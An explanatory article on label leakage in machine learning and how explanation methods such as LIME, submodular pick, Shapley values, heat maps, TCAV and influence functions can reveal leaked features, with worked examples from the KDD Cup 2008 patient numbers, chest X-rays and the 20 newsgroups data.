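# Finding leaked labels with model explanations, and judging whether a model can be trusted

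## What label leakage is and why test scores miss it

Label leakage occurs when the data behind a machine-learning model contains information about the right answer that would not legitimately be available when the model is used. A model built on such data can do very well in tests and then fail in practice, where that information is missing. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) counted 294 scientific papers in 17 fields with some kind of leakage. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. One way to look for leaks is to show people which information a model's predictions depend on and ask whether those reasons make sense.

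### Features, labels and scores

A model here is a program that takes in facts about a case and outputs a prediction. Developers build it by collecting examples with known answers and running a training algorithm, rather than by writing its rules by hand. The algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions fit those answers as closely as possible. The answer attached to each example is its label, and the pieces of information the model can use are its features, such as columns of a table, words of a text, or regions of an image. In a table of hospital patients, each row is an example, age and blood pressure are features, and the label might be whether the patient turned out to have cancer. Training does not favor features that a doctor would find sensible, so if room numbers happen to correlate with diagnoses in the examples, the model may well end up using them.

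A large enough model can fit its training examples by memorising them, so developers set some examples aside before training, often a random fifth or quarter, and check the model's predictions on those. This gives the held-out score. The held-out examples are new to the model, but they come from the same dataset as the training examples. Outside data, collected separately at another place or time, are a harder test but also harder to get.

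Many of the scores below are AUCs (areas under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen example with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen example without it. Random guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1.

In this field, an explanation is an account of what a prediction depended on. For a program that sorts messages by topic, it might be a short list of the words that most influenced the prediction. If those words all come from the message header, as they can with the 20 newsgroups collection of online posts, the person reading the list has a reason to doubt the model, however high its score. Below, "the inspector" means the person reading the explanation, whether or not they know anything about machine learning.

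### What makes information legitimate

In *Leakage in Data Mining* (2011), Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich give the standard definition of leakage as the introduction of information about the target (the label) that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding what counts as legitimately available. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, requires that the information be legitimately available at prediction time. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) adds that the answer also depends on the target population and the intended use. The same column can therefore be a leak for one purpose and a legitimate feature for another.

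Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) define the timing requirement exactly in *Medical Data Mining*. Each case has features *x* and a label *y*. The model predicts *y* at time *t*(*x*), and events determine *y* only later, at *t*(*x*) + Δ*t*. A training example is clean if every value in *x* was on record at *t*(*x*) and nothing that happened afterwards changed it, including the discovery of *y* itself. Data that meet this condition cannot leak, but the condition is hard to meet because organisations continually update their databases and seldom keep the old versions.

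Rosset and colleagues ran into this problem in a project at IBM to predict which companies would buy its products. The features described each company up to a fixed date, such as the end of 2006, and the label was whether it bought a given product in the following year. The team then added text from the companies' websites, but could get only the current versions. The name of one product, Websphere, often appeared on the sites of companies that had bought it. A model trained on this text would predict that companies mentioning Websphere were likely to buy it, when they had probably added the word after buying.

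Timing does not settle every case. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss a model that predicted high blood pressure from features that included drugs for treating it. The model would not have this information for a new patient with no diagnosis, and the prediction would be pointless for a patient already on the drugs, since a doctor has made the diagnosis. Kidney disease poses a similar problem, because doctors diagnose it from particular laboratory values. In *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026), every model that received those values as features reached an accuracy between 98.75% and 100%, regardless of how well it had done without them. The models had in effect reconstructed the diagnostic rule, which is of little help in finding the disease early.

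### Spurious correlations and surprising predictors

A leak differs from a spurious correlation, although the two overlap and writers often confuse them. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one that comes from chance or from a third factor driving both quantities. Machine-learning researchers use the term more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read a sample of the field's papers and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Most objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, would not carry over to new data, would not be used by a human, or did harm. Researchers also generally use related terms such as "shortcut" informally, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). Here, a spurious correlation means a link between a feature and the label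 that holds in the dataset but is unreliable where the model will be used.

Chest X-rays are a well-documented example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with images from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each. Bell and Wang recount that one clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. The token is there at prediction time, so it passes the timing test, but its link to pneumonia has no reason to hold at a third hospital. Kapoor and Narayanan's definition of leakage includes this case, as a bias in the choice of test data. It is still useful to distinguish this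 problem from leakage that fails the timing test, because an inspector checks for one by asking whether the information would still mean the same thing, and for the other by asking whether it would be available at all.

Some features look just as odd but are fine. In Bell and Wang's example, moonlight does not cause tides, but the two are correlated because the phase of the moon drives both. Statisticians would call this correlation spurious, but it is stable, so a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well. Rosset and colleagues' account of leakage also allows non-causal associations, as long as they are legitimately useful for prediction. An inspector who rejected every feature that a human expert would not have thought of would reject good models along with bad ones.

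A dataset artefact is a pattern that comes from how people collected or prepared the data, not from the thing they want to predict. Many leaks and spurious correlations begin as artefacts.

### The patient numbers in the KDD Cup 2008

The medical division of Siemens ran the 2008 KDD Cup, a yearly data mining contest, on breast cancer. The training data covered 1,712 patients, of whom 118 had cancer. Siemens software had marked 102,294 suspicious spots in their mammograms, 623 of them malignant, and described each spot with 117 numbers. The organisers did not tell contestants what the numbers meant. Each patient also had an identification number, which should carry no medical information.

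The winning team, from IBM and Tel Aviv University, looked at the identification numbers anyway. As Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, report, these fell into three separate ranges. Among the 254 patients with numbers below 20,000, 36% had cancer. Among the 414 with numbers between 100,000 and 500,000, 1% did. The remaining 1,044 patients had numbers above 4,000,000, and 1.7% of them had cancer. That last range hid a further split. All 18 of its sick patients had numbers between 4,000,000 and 4,870,000, and only 3 healthy patients shared that stretch with them. Cutting the top range at 4,870,000 gives four groups:

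| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% (18 of 21) |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The share across all patients was about 7%. On these figures, ranking patients by group alone, without using any images, gives an AUC of roughly 0.95.

Perlich and colleagues guessed that the data came from several institutions, perhaps a screening centre with few cancers and a treatment centre with many, and that each had its own block of numbers. The organisers later gave a somewhat different explanation, saying they had combined data from different periods to get more cancer cases. Either way, the number reflects how the dataset was put together and would be worthless for a new patient.

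Even so, Rosset and colleagues, who include the same team, did not think it obvious that a patient number must always be a leak. If patients ended up in a group because they had cancer, as seems to have happened here, using the number breaks the timing rule. But if the groups reflected, say, regions with different rates of breast cancer, a model meant for all those regions could legitimately use the difference, though it would do better with the region itself than with a range of patient numbers. Deciding between these readings required knowing how the numbers came about, which the table above does not show.

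The team tested whether the obvious remedy, deleting the patient number column, would have been enough. If images from different sources differed slightly, for instance because the machines had different settings, the 117 image features might reveal the source by themselves. The team used only the non-malignant spots, because malignant ones were known to be more frequent in some groups and would have distorted the result. It then trained a simple model to predict a spot's group from the 117 features. The AUC was 0.865 for the group with patient numbers below 20,000 and 0.75 for the group above 4,870,000. So when one random spot came from the lowest range and another from elsewhere, the model gave the higher score to the one from the lowest range 86.5% of the time, without using the patient number.

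The test does not show what the difference in the images was. It could have come from machine settings, for example, or from real differences between the groups of patients. Whatever the difference was, any reasonable model could infer the source to some extent, and from the source the likely rate of cancer. Perlich and colleagues concluded that every contestant had unknowingly gained from the leak and that all the reported results were probably too high.

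This leak is much easier for an inspector to spot in one form than in the other. Almost anyone would be suspicious of an explanation that ranked "patient number" first. The model could be getting the same information from a few of 117 unnamed image measurements, but an explanation that listed those would probably alarm no one.

### Why a held-out split inherits the leak

A random split divides the rows of one table into a training set and a test set. Apart from chance differences, features are related to the label in the same way in both sets. The test score is therefore a sound estimate of how well the model would do on more rows from that table, with the same leak. Developers go wrong when they use it to estimate how well the model will do on next year's patients.

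In the KDD Cup, using the leak improved a model's score on the held-out data. The organisers had assembled the separate test set in a similar way to the training data, so the pattern in the patient numbers held there too. One of the two tasks was to name as many patients as possible who were certainly healthy, and a single cancer patient on the list meant disqualification. Models without the patient number typically included their first cancer patient within about 200 names, while models with it reached around 1,100. Perlich and colleagues submitted 1,020 names and won by a wide margin. Most of their model's lead on that task came from the pattern in the patient numbers, which no clinic could use.

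Zech and colleagues trained a network on the pooled X-rays from both hospitals. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by hospital alone had an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled held-out set. When the held-out images were separated by hospital, the network's AUC was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the National Institutes of Health. Much of the pooled score came from pairs in which the sick patient was at one hospital and the healthy patient at the other, and recognising the hospital is enough to rank most of those pairs correctly.

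The difference between the hospitals could have had other causes, so the team also built artificial cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only the pneumonia rates. With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own held-out images. With a tenfold difference between the hospitals, the held-out score went up, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. This is fairly direct evidence that the imbalance itself can inflate a score.

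Splitting the data more carefully prevents some kinds of leakage, those in which test examples influence training. Sharma measured several of these on eight datasets. Adding copies of a fifth of the test examples to the training set raised the AUC by 1.52 percentage points on average, and using the test labels to choose features raised it by 1.93. A developer who splits the data first and does everything else with only the training part avoids both. But this can give false comfort, because careful splitting doesn't remove a leaked feature, which is already in every row before the split. Sharma's benchmark leaves out such features, so its modest figures don't show how much they can raise the AUC.

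A test split can expose a problem only if it divides the data in the way the model will have to generalise, such as from earlier dates to later ones or from one hospital to another. Random splits mix early and late rows, so they hide any advantage a model gets from seeing the future. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found that this advantage averaged 0.023 AUC across 14 datasets with genuine timestamps. Splitting by date or hospital reveals this kind of fault if somebody has thought of it and the dataset records the date or hospital. Explanations are attractive because they might reveal a fault that nobody had thought of.

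### Trusting a prediction and trusting a model

People can trust a single prediction or trust a model. Trusting a prediction means being willing to act on it, as when a radiologist orders a biopsy because the program has flagged a spot. Trusting a model means being willing to use it on future cases. A leak can justify the first kind of trust without justifying the second. Suppose a model built on the KDD Cup data gives a high cancer score to a patient numbered 4,500,000. Within that dataset the prediction is probably right, since 18 of the 21 patients in that range of patient numbers were sick. But a hospital would be making a mistake if it installed the model because of such successes. Conversely, a sound model will get some patients wrong, so one bad prediction is a poor reason to discard it.

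Leakage is mainly a question of whether to trust the model as a whole. Many explanations cover only one prediction at a time, so the inspector has to judge the whole model from a handful of cases. Inspectors may also act differently from what they tell an interviewer, so reliance, which means acting on the model's output, needs to be measured separately from stated trust.

More trust is no improvement if the model is faulty. The trust worth having is warranted trust, which is higher for sound models than for faulty ones, and a simple measure of it is the difference between two shares:

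*warranted trust = (share of sound models accepted) − (share of faulty models accepted)*

Suppose inspectors judge 20 sound models and 20 faulty ones. Without explanations, they accept 16 of the sound models and 14 of the faulty ones, so the measure is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. One kind of explanation makes all the models look more convincing, and the inspectors accept 18 and 17. The measure falls to 0.05 even though trust has risen. Another kind makes the inspectors warier, and they accept 12 and 4. This raises the measure to 0.40, although overall acceptance is down from 75% without explanations to 40%. The measure is zero if inspectors accept everything or reject everything, and negative if they accept faulty models more often than sound ones.

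Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index and use it for medical tests. To compute it, experimenters have to know which models are faulty, so they usually add a false cue, called a planted artefact, to the training data on purpose. The index also treats rejecting a sound model as just as bad as accepting a faulty one. In a cancer clinic, accepting a faulty model could do far more harm, so a decision there would have to weight the two shares accordingly.

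## Explaining single predictions and choosing which ones to read

The patient number in the KDD Cup data was a single column, and the winning team thought to look at it. A text classifier can have tens of thousands of columns, one for each word in its vocabulary, and many models combine them in ways that nobody can read off. One way round this is to treat the model as a sealed box, change the input a little and record how the output changes. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed the best-known method of this kind, LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Local" means that each explanation covers one prediction and inputs similar to it. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model. By January 2025 more than 21,000 papers had cited theirs, according to Knab, Marton and colleagues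 (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*

### How LIME explains one prediction

LIME first divides the input into pieces that a person can recognise. In a text these are the distinct words, and in a photograph they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The model may use a less readable input, such as long lists of numbers that stand for words, but the explanation refers only to the pieces.

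The program then makes copies of the input, each with some pieces removed or replaced, and runs the model on every copy. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how this works for text. For each copy, the program randomly chooses how many distinct words to delete, then which ones, and removes every occurrence of each. It makes 5,000 copies by default. In photographs, it greys out superpixels. A table row can't simply omit a value such as age, so the program draws a replacement.

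A copy that has lost most of its words says little about the original message, so each copy gets a proximity weight that shrinks as more words go missing. Finally, the program fits a simple formula that adds up one number for each piece present. It chooses the numbers so that the formula matches the model's scores as closely as possible, with near copies counting for more than distant ones. Those numbers are the explanation. The formula to minimise is the weighted squared loss:

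*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*ₓ) = Σ *π*ₓ(*z*) · [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)]²

- *x* is the original input, *z* is a perturbed copy, and the sum runs over all the copies.
- *z*′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which pieces the copy kept.
- *f*(*z*) is the model's score for the copy, usually its probability for one class.
- *g*(*z*′) is the simple formula's score for the same copy, the sum of the numbers for the pieces it kept.
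- *π*ₓ(*z*) is the proximity weight, exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/*σ*²), where *D* is the distance between copy and original, and the width *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

A formula with 300 words is hard to read, so Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most *K* words (6 or 10 in their experiments). Because trying every set of *K* words would take too long, the program selects them with Lasso, a kind of regression that pushes the weights of less useful features to zero. It then refits the formula with only the selected words.

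### A message with three words

Suppose a model sorts messages into atheism and Christianity, and one message consists of the words "Posting", "Host" and "God". Unknown to the inspector, the model computes

atheism score = 0.2 + 0.6 (Posting) + 0.2 (Host) − 0.3 (God)

where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. This score isn't a probability, so it can fall below zero. Deleting words gives eight possible versions of the message. The last column shows their proximity weights at the default width of the text software, calculated from Mardaoui and Garreau's formula.

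| Words kept | Atheism score | Proximity weight |
|---|---|---|
| Posting, Host, God | 0.7 | 1 |
| Host, God | 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Posting, God | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Posting, Host | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Posting | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Host | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| God | −0.1 | 0.24 |
| None | 0.2 | 0.0003 |

Deleting "Posting" lowers the score by 0.6 whichever other words remain, for example from 0.7 to 0.1 or from 0.8 to 0.2. Deleting "Host" always lowers it by 0.2, and deleting "God" always raises it by 0.3. A formula with coefficients of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.3 and a constant of 0.2 matches all eight scores exactly. Its loss is zero, and any other choice of these four numbers would give a higher loss. The proximity weights make no difference here because there are no errors to weight.

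The constant, or intercept, is the score for a message with all its words removed. Ribeiro and colleagues leave it out of their written formula, but the software fits one. Without it, the formula would have to give an empty message a score of zero, and the missing 0.2 would distort the other numbers. If all eight versions counted equally, the best fit without a constant would be 0.7, 0.3 and −0.2.

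Real models are seldom this simple. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a message contains "Posting" or "Host" or both, and 0 otherwise. In a message containing only these two words, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so an inspector who tried only single deletions would conclude that neither mattered. LIME also tries deleting both. If the four possible versions of the message count equally, the best fit gives each word 0.5, with an intercept of 0.25, which at least warns the inspector about both words. But if the width is so narrow that the version without either word gets almost no weight compared with the others, the best fit has an intercept of 1 and nearly zero for both words, and the explanation no longer shows the leak even though the model and the message are the same.

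The width can also matter in real texts. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted LIME's number for the word "came" in one document and found it negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose the width. They also proved that if a model only checks whether one particular word is present, LIME will, given enough copies, assign 1 to that word and 0 to all the others. For small decision trees that check for several words, LIME gives those words large numbers and the rest small ones. An inspector can therefore expect LIME to expose a crude dependence on a header word, at least in a short text. The guarantee is weak for longer texts because the number of copies it requires grows with as much as the ninth power of the number of distinct words.

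### "Posting" in the 20 newsgroups data

The 20 newsgroups collection, long used to compare text classifiers, contains about 18,000 posts from internet discussion groups. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a hard-to-interpret version of a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, on posts from the atheism and Christianity groups. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. When they ran LIME on one prediction, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

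The first two words come from a header line, NNTP-Posting-Host, which records the computer that sent the message. "Re" is the usual start of a reply's subject line. The held-out posts had the same quirk. An accompanying blog post, *LIME* (2016), describes a random forest trained on the same two groups, which averages the votes of 500 decision trees. It reached 92.4% accuracy on the test set, where "Posting" appeared in almost 20% of the examples, only two of them from the Christianity group. For one post, the forest gave atheism a probability of 0.57, and LIME attributed 0.14 of this to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP". Subtracting both leaves 0.31, and deleting the two words from the post brought the forest's probability close to that.

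"Posting" cannot account for all of the classifier's 94% accuracy. If the two classes were equally large, a rule that predicted "atheism" whenever the word appeared and "Christianity" otherwise would be right about 72% of the time. The rest must come partly from real differences in subject matter and partly, no doubt, from other artefacts. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the classifier relied on the names of people who posted often when they removed the headers, so an inspector who deletes one leak should check for others.

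*The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, from the Python library scikit-learn, had warned about this artefact before LIME existed. Its example is a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model with one number for each word and topic, trained to tell four of the groups apart. The classifier's most informative words included fragments of e-mail addresses and the names of regular posters. Its F-score was 0.88 on the original test posts and 0.78 once headers, signatures and quoted messages were stripped from them. The F-score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of posts assigned to a group that belong there with the share of the group's posts that the model finds. It fell to 0.73 when the training posts were stripped as well, but that test also used another variant of naive Bayes, so the last drop may have two causes.

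The library still leaves this material in by default because its filter relies on rough rules. In a current example, scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, "caltech" is one of the top five words for atheism. The word comes from the email address of someone other posters repeatedly quoted.

Developers can read such words directly from a simple model like naive Bayes. LIME can produce a similar list for models without readable per-word numbers, but only for one post at a time. Reading posts without explanations seems to be a poor substitute. Ribeiro and colleagues point to a study by Groce and colleagues in which participants looked at many of a newsgroup classifier's mistakes and did not notice the problem.

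### The pick step

A dataset of this size yields thousands of explanations, but an inspector will read perhaps ten of them. Ribeiro and colleagues call the number of explanations someone is willing to read the "budget", *B*, and they call choosing the cases the "pick step". Their method, submodular pick, looks for cases whose explanations together cover as many important features as possible without repeating one another.

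The program starts by running LIME on every candidate case. It puts the results in a table *W*, where *W*ᵢⱼ is the size of word *j*'s number in the explanation of case *i*, ignoring any minus sign, and is zero if the explanation doesn't include the word. The importance of word *j* is the square root of its column total:

*I*ⱼ = √(Σᵢ *W*ᵢⱼ)

The coverage of a set *V* of cases is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations:

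*c*(*V*) = Σⱼ *I*ⱼ · 1[some case *i* in *V* has *W*ᵢⱼ > 0]

The last term is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so a word counts only once however many of the chosen cases contain it. Finding the best set would mean comparing an enormous number of combinations, so the program builds the set greedily, adding whichever case raises the coverage most until it reaches the budget. The coverage a case would add never increases as the set grows, a property called submodularity. This guarantees that the greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

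Suppose there are four documents, and every word in their explanations has the number 1. "Posting" appears in three explanations, so its importance is √3 ≈ 1.73. "God" and "Host" appear in two each and get √2 ≈ 1.41, while "Re" and "Church" appear in one each and get 1.

| Document | Words in its explanation | Coverage if chosen first | Coverage added after document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Posting, God | 3.15 | 1.41 |
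| 2 | Posting, Host | 3.15 | 0 |
| 3 | Posting, Host, Re | 4.15 | (already chosen) |
| 4 | God, Church | 2.41 | 2.41 |

The program chooses document 3 first. Document 2 would then add nothing, since both its words are already covered, and document 1 would add only "God". Document 4 would add "God" and "Church", so the program chooses it second, although it initially had the lowest coverage. With a budget of two, the inspector reads one explanation full of header words and one about religion, which together cover all five words.

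But the inspector can't tell from those two picks that "Posting" appears in three of the four explanations. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues make this criticism of the method in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019). They suggest grouping similar explanations, then showing a typical one from each group along with the group's size. They tried this on artificial data in which one feature determined the class in 75% of cases and another feature in the rest. Their program divided 2,000 test cases into groups of 1,436 and 564, close to the true proportions. An inspector could use the group sizes to estimate roughly how many predictions depend on a suspicious word.

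Submodular pick also takes a lot of computation because it needs an explanation for every case before it can choose any, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes for one from Google's Inception image network. At that rate, explaining predictions for 1,000 photographs would take about a week. Choosing which explanations to show then takes seconds, both with submodular pick and with a newer method, *ExplainReduce* (2025), which also accepts explanations from methods other than LIME.

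Photographs pose a further difficulty, which Ribeiro and colleagues left open. A patch in one picture has no obvious counterpart in the next, whereas the word "Posting" is the same feature in every message. The program could count the metal token in the corner of a chest X-ray as important only if that token shared a column with the tokens in other X-rays.

### How a leak can stay hidden

LIME can only attribute a prediction to the pieces of the input it removes. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone is spread over the whole picture, so the presence or absence of any one patch cannot explain the prediction. A leak can be spread over the whole input in the same way. If two hospitals' scanners produced slightly different contrast, a network could tell the hospitals apart without depending on any particular region, and the patches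 LIME highlighted might look medically sensible. In a text, the leak might be in the message's length or word order.

A model's reliance on something missing from the input is just as hard to find. The text version only deletes words, so an explanation never includes a word that the message does not contain. But 78% of the training posts in the newsgroup example lack "Posting", and a model could well treat its absence as evidence of Christianity. The explanation for such a post would list other words, and the inspector would have to read an atheist post to find the artefact.

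The word limit hides leaks that are spread across many features. If a model infers a mammogram's source from many of the KDD Cup's 117 measurements, each may matter too little to appear in a list of six. Raising the limit would include more of them but make the list harder to read.

Random sampling introduces noise, particularly in long texts. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that the usual sampling also ignores how features depend on each other, so in a table it can produce records of people who could not exist. The paper also reports that LIME can miss variables that matter locally. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured the noise on census records, using a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Patel replaced exact ages with the midpoints of age brackets, in six different ways, and explained the same 120 predictions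 each time with 5,000 copies per explanation. In four of the six, LIME's number for age changed no more than it did when Patel reran LIME on the original record. A change in a feature's importance between two explanations may therefore be noise, which an inspector can easily check for by rerunning LIME a few times.

Knab and colleagues list nearly 50 variants of LIME, about 20 of which aim to make explanations more stable. They found no code for half of the methods, and most papers compared their variant only with the original, so it is hard to say which one an inspector should use. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that the original remains popular despite its instability.

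Even perfect explanations reveal an artefact only if the inspector reads ones that contain it. If an artefact appears in 22% of explanations, the chance of seeing it at least once in six random ones is 1 − 0.78⁶, or about 77%. If it appears in 1%, the chance of seeing it in ten random explanations is only about 10%, and the inspector would need to read about 300 for a 95% chance.

The pick step favours words that appear often and is not designed to find rare artefacts. Suppose that, in 1,000 explanations, an artefact has a weight of 1 in two and an ordinary word has a weight of 0.1 in 400. The artefact's importance is √2 ≈ 1.4 and the ordinary word's is √40 ≈ 6.3, although the artefact matters ten times as much wherever it occurs. Each word counts only once towards the coverage score, so a large enough budget would eventually reach the artefact, but a budget of ten explanations may well miss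 it.

Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, tested the square-root importance. They trained one network to classify posts from all 20 newsgroups and another to tell positive from negative reviews, ranked the words by importance, and deleted them from the test documents in that order. The first deletions changed the predictions no more than deleting random words did, whereas with a good ranking they would have changed them most. The ranking as a whole was only slightly better than chance, and it placed common words and punctuation too high.

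Dividing a word's total by the number of explanations that include it worked better, as did reducing the importance of words whose influence was spread over many topics. The second correction looks promising for leaks like "Posting", which pointed almost entirely to one class. The experiment tested the ranking of words, but not whether people learn more from the cases that a better ranking would select.

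### Tests with simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME with simulated users, programs that follow a fixed rule for responding to explanations. The models had to classify 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews as positive or negative. To check faithfulness, the researchers trained models that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words each explanation should include. LIME's explanations included more than 90% of those words on average.

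Next they labeled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing those features from the review changed it. The simulated user removed any untrustworthy words in the explanation from LIME's simple formula and checked whether the formula's answer changed. The user judged predictions more accurately with LIME than with the three alternatives, one of which picked words at random, on both datasets and for every type of model.

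The last test is closest to the problem of leakage. The team added ten artificial features, each appearing in 10% of one class and 20% of the other in the training and validation data, but in 10% of both classes in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests whose test accuracies differed by at least 5% but whose validation accuracies, within 0.1% of each other, were too close to show which model was better. The simulated user looked at a limited number of explanations for each model, marked every artificial feature that appeared, and chose the model with fewer predictions that depended on the marked features. Across 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick led to the right choice most often, and its advantage over LIME with random cases was largest when the user saw only a few explanations.

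These results depend on a simulated user who recognises every bad feature it encounters and never rejects a good one, so the tests measure whether the explanations contain the necessary information. A person might see nothing wrong with "Posting", or might object to a sound word. Ribeiro and colleagues also ran experiments with people, who chose between two newsgroup classifiers, removed words from one, and judged a model that used snow to tell huskies from wolves.

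## Other kinds of explanation and searches across a whole dataset

LIME can miss a cue that covers a whole picture, that many features share, or that occurs in only a few cases. Other methods compute different things, and some can find these cues.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. SHAP, one of the methods that Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) describe in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, treats the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings. Imagine starting with no features and adding them one at a time. A feature's contribution is the change in the model's score when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average contribution over every possible order of arrival:

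*φ*ⱼ = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*) ]

- *n* is the number of features, and *S* runs over every set of features that leaves out feature *j*.
- *v*(*S*) is the model's score when it has only the features in *S*.
- The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* arrive before *j*.

With the model that outputs 1 if a message contains "Posting" or "Host" or both, whichever word is added first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each word comes first in half the orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.5. LIME gave the same answer only at a suitable width, whereas Shapley values have no width to set. Shapley values also always add up to the difference between the prediction and the score with no features, so the whole effect of a leak must appear somewhere in the list.

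A leak may show up in very small amounts. Suppose ten columns of a hospital table each reveal which clinic a patient came from, and any one of them is enough to raise the model's score by 0.5. If the explanation splits the credit equally, each column gets 0.05, and an inspector who reads only the top few features could miss them all.

The number of sets also doubles with each added feature and passes a billion at 30 features, so software estimates the values from a sample of sets. As with LIME, the software must fill in substitutes for missing table values, and the choice of substitute affects the result.

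### Gradient heat maps

The derivative, or gradient, of a neural network's score for a class with respect to one pixel measures how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. A single backward pass computes the derivatives for all the pixels, and colouring each pixel by the size of its derivative produces a heat map. The method needs access to the inside of the network, but it is much faster than running the network on thousands of altered copies of the image. It suits a small cue in a definite place, such as the metal token in the corner of a chest X-ray.

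A derivative measures the effect of a tiny change, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing something. If the score rises as a tag becomes visible and then levels off, the derivative at a fully visible tag is close to zero, even though the prediction depends on the tag. Integrated gradients, a variant of the method, avoids this by adding up the derivatives along a path from a blank image to the real one. Grad-CAM, another variant, works from the network's last convolutional layer and produces a coarser map.

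Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead divides up the model's output score. It works backwards from the output, and each neuron passes its share of the score to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron has a share of 0.6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 0.4 and 0.2. The final pixel scores add up to the model's output, as Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) explain in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*.

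All these maps show where the evidence is, but not what it is. A bright patch on grass could mean that the model is using the grass's colour, its texture, or something lying in it. Like LIME, the maps can also miss a cue that covers the whole image evenly.

### Concept activation tests

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) can check for a quality that has no particular location. It should help with Ribeiro and colleagues' example of sepia-toned photographs labelled "retro". The inspector runs some sepia photographs and some random ones through the network, which represents each photograph at one of its inner layers as a list of numbers, called activations. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector *v* is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the sepia side.

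The program then takes photographs from the "retro" class and calculates whether nudging their activations in that direction would raise the "retro" score:

TCAV score = share of photographs *x* in the class for which ∇*h*(*a*(*x*)) · *v* > 0

Here *a*(*x*) is the list of activations and *h* is the rest of the network, which turns activations into the class score. Repeating the procedure with vectors made from random photographs shows what scores to expect by chance.

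The score measures how often the concept pushes the prediction upwards, not how strongly, so a weak influence can get a high score. The examples may also share something besides the concept. For example, if most of the sepia photographs are portraits, the vector may partly represent faces. The main limitation is that somebody has to suspect the cue before testing for it. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* that methods that start from chosen concepts are less useful when nobody knows the relevant cues.

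### Influential training examples

Influence functions trace a prediction back to the training data. They estimate how the model's error on a test case would change if one training example had counted slightly more. Retraining the model once for every example would take far too long, so the method uses an approximation:

*I*(*z*, *z*_test) = −∇*L*(*z*_test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

*L* is the model's error (loss) on an example, ∇ is the derivative with respect to the model's parameters, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. A negative result means that giving training example *z* more weight would reduce the error on the test case. The inspector can rank the training examples by this number.

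The method can expose faults in individual training examples. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10% of the training examples and showed that influence functions could help find them. A training example that duplicates a test case should also rank high, which would reveal the leak. But the ranking does not show why an example mattered, so the inspector may have to read several long documents and guess what they have in common.

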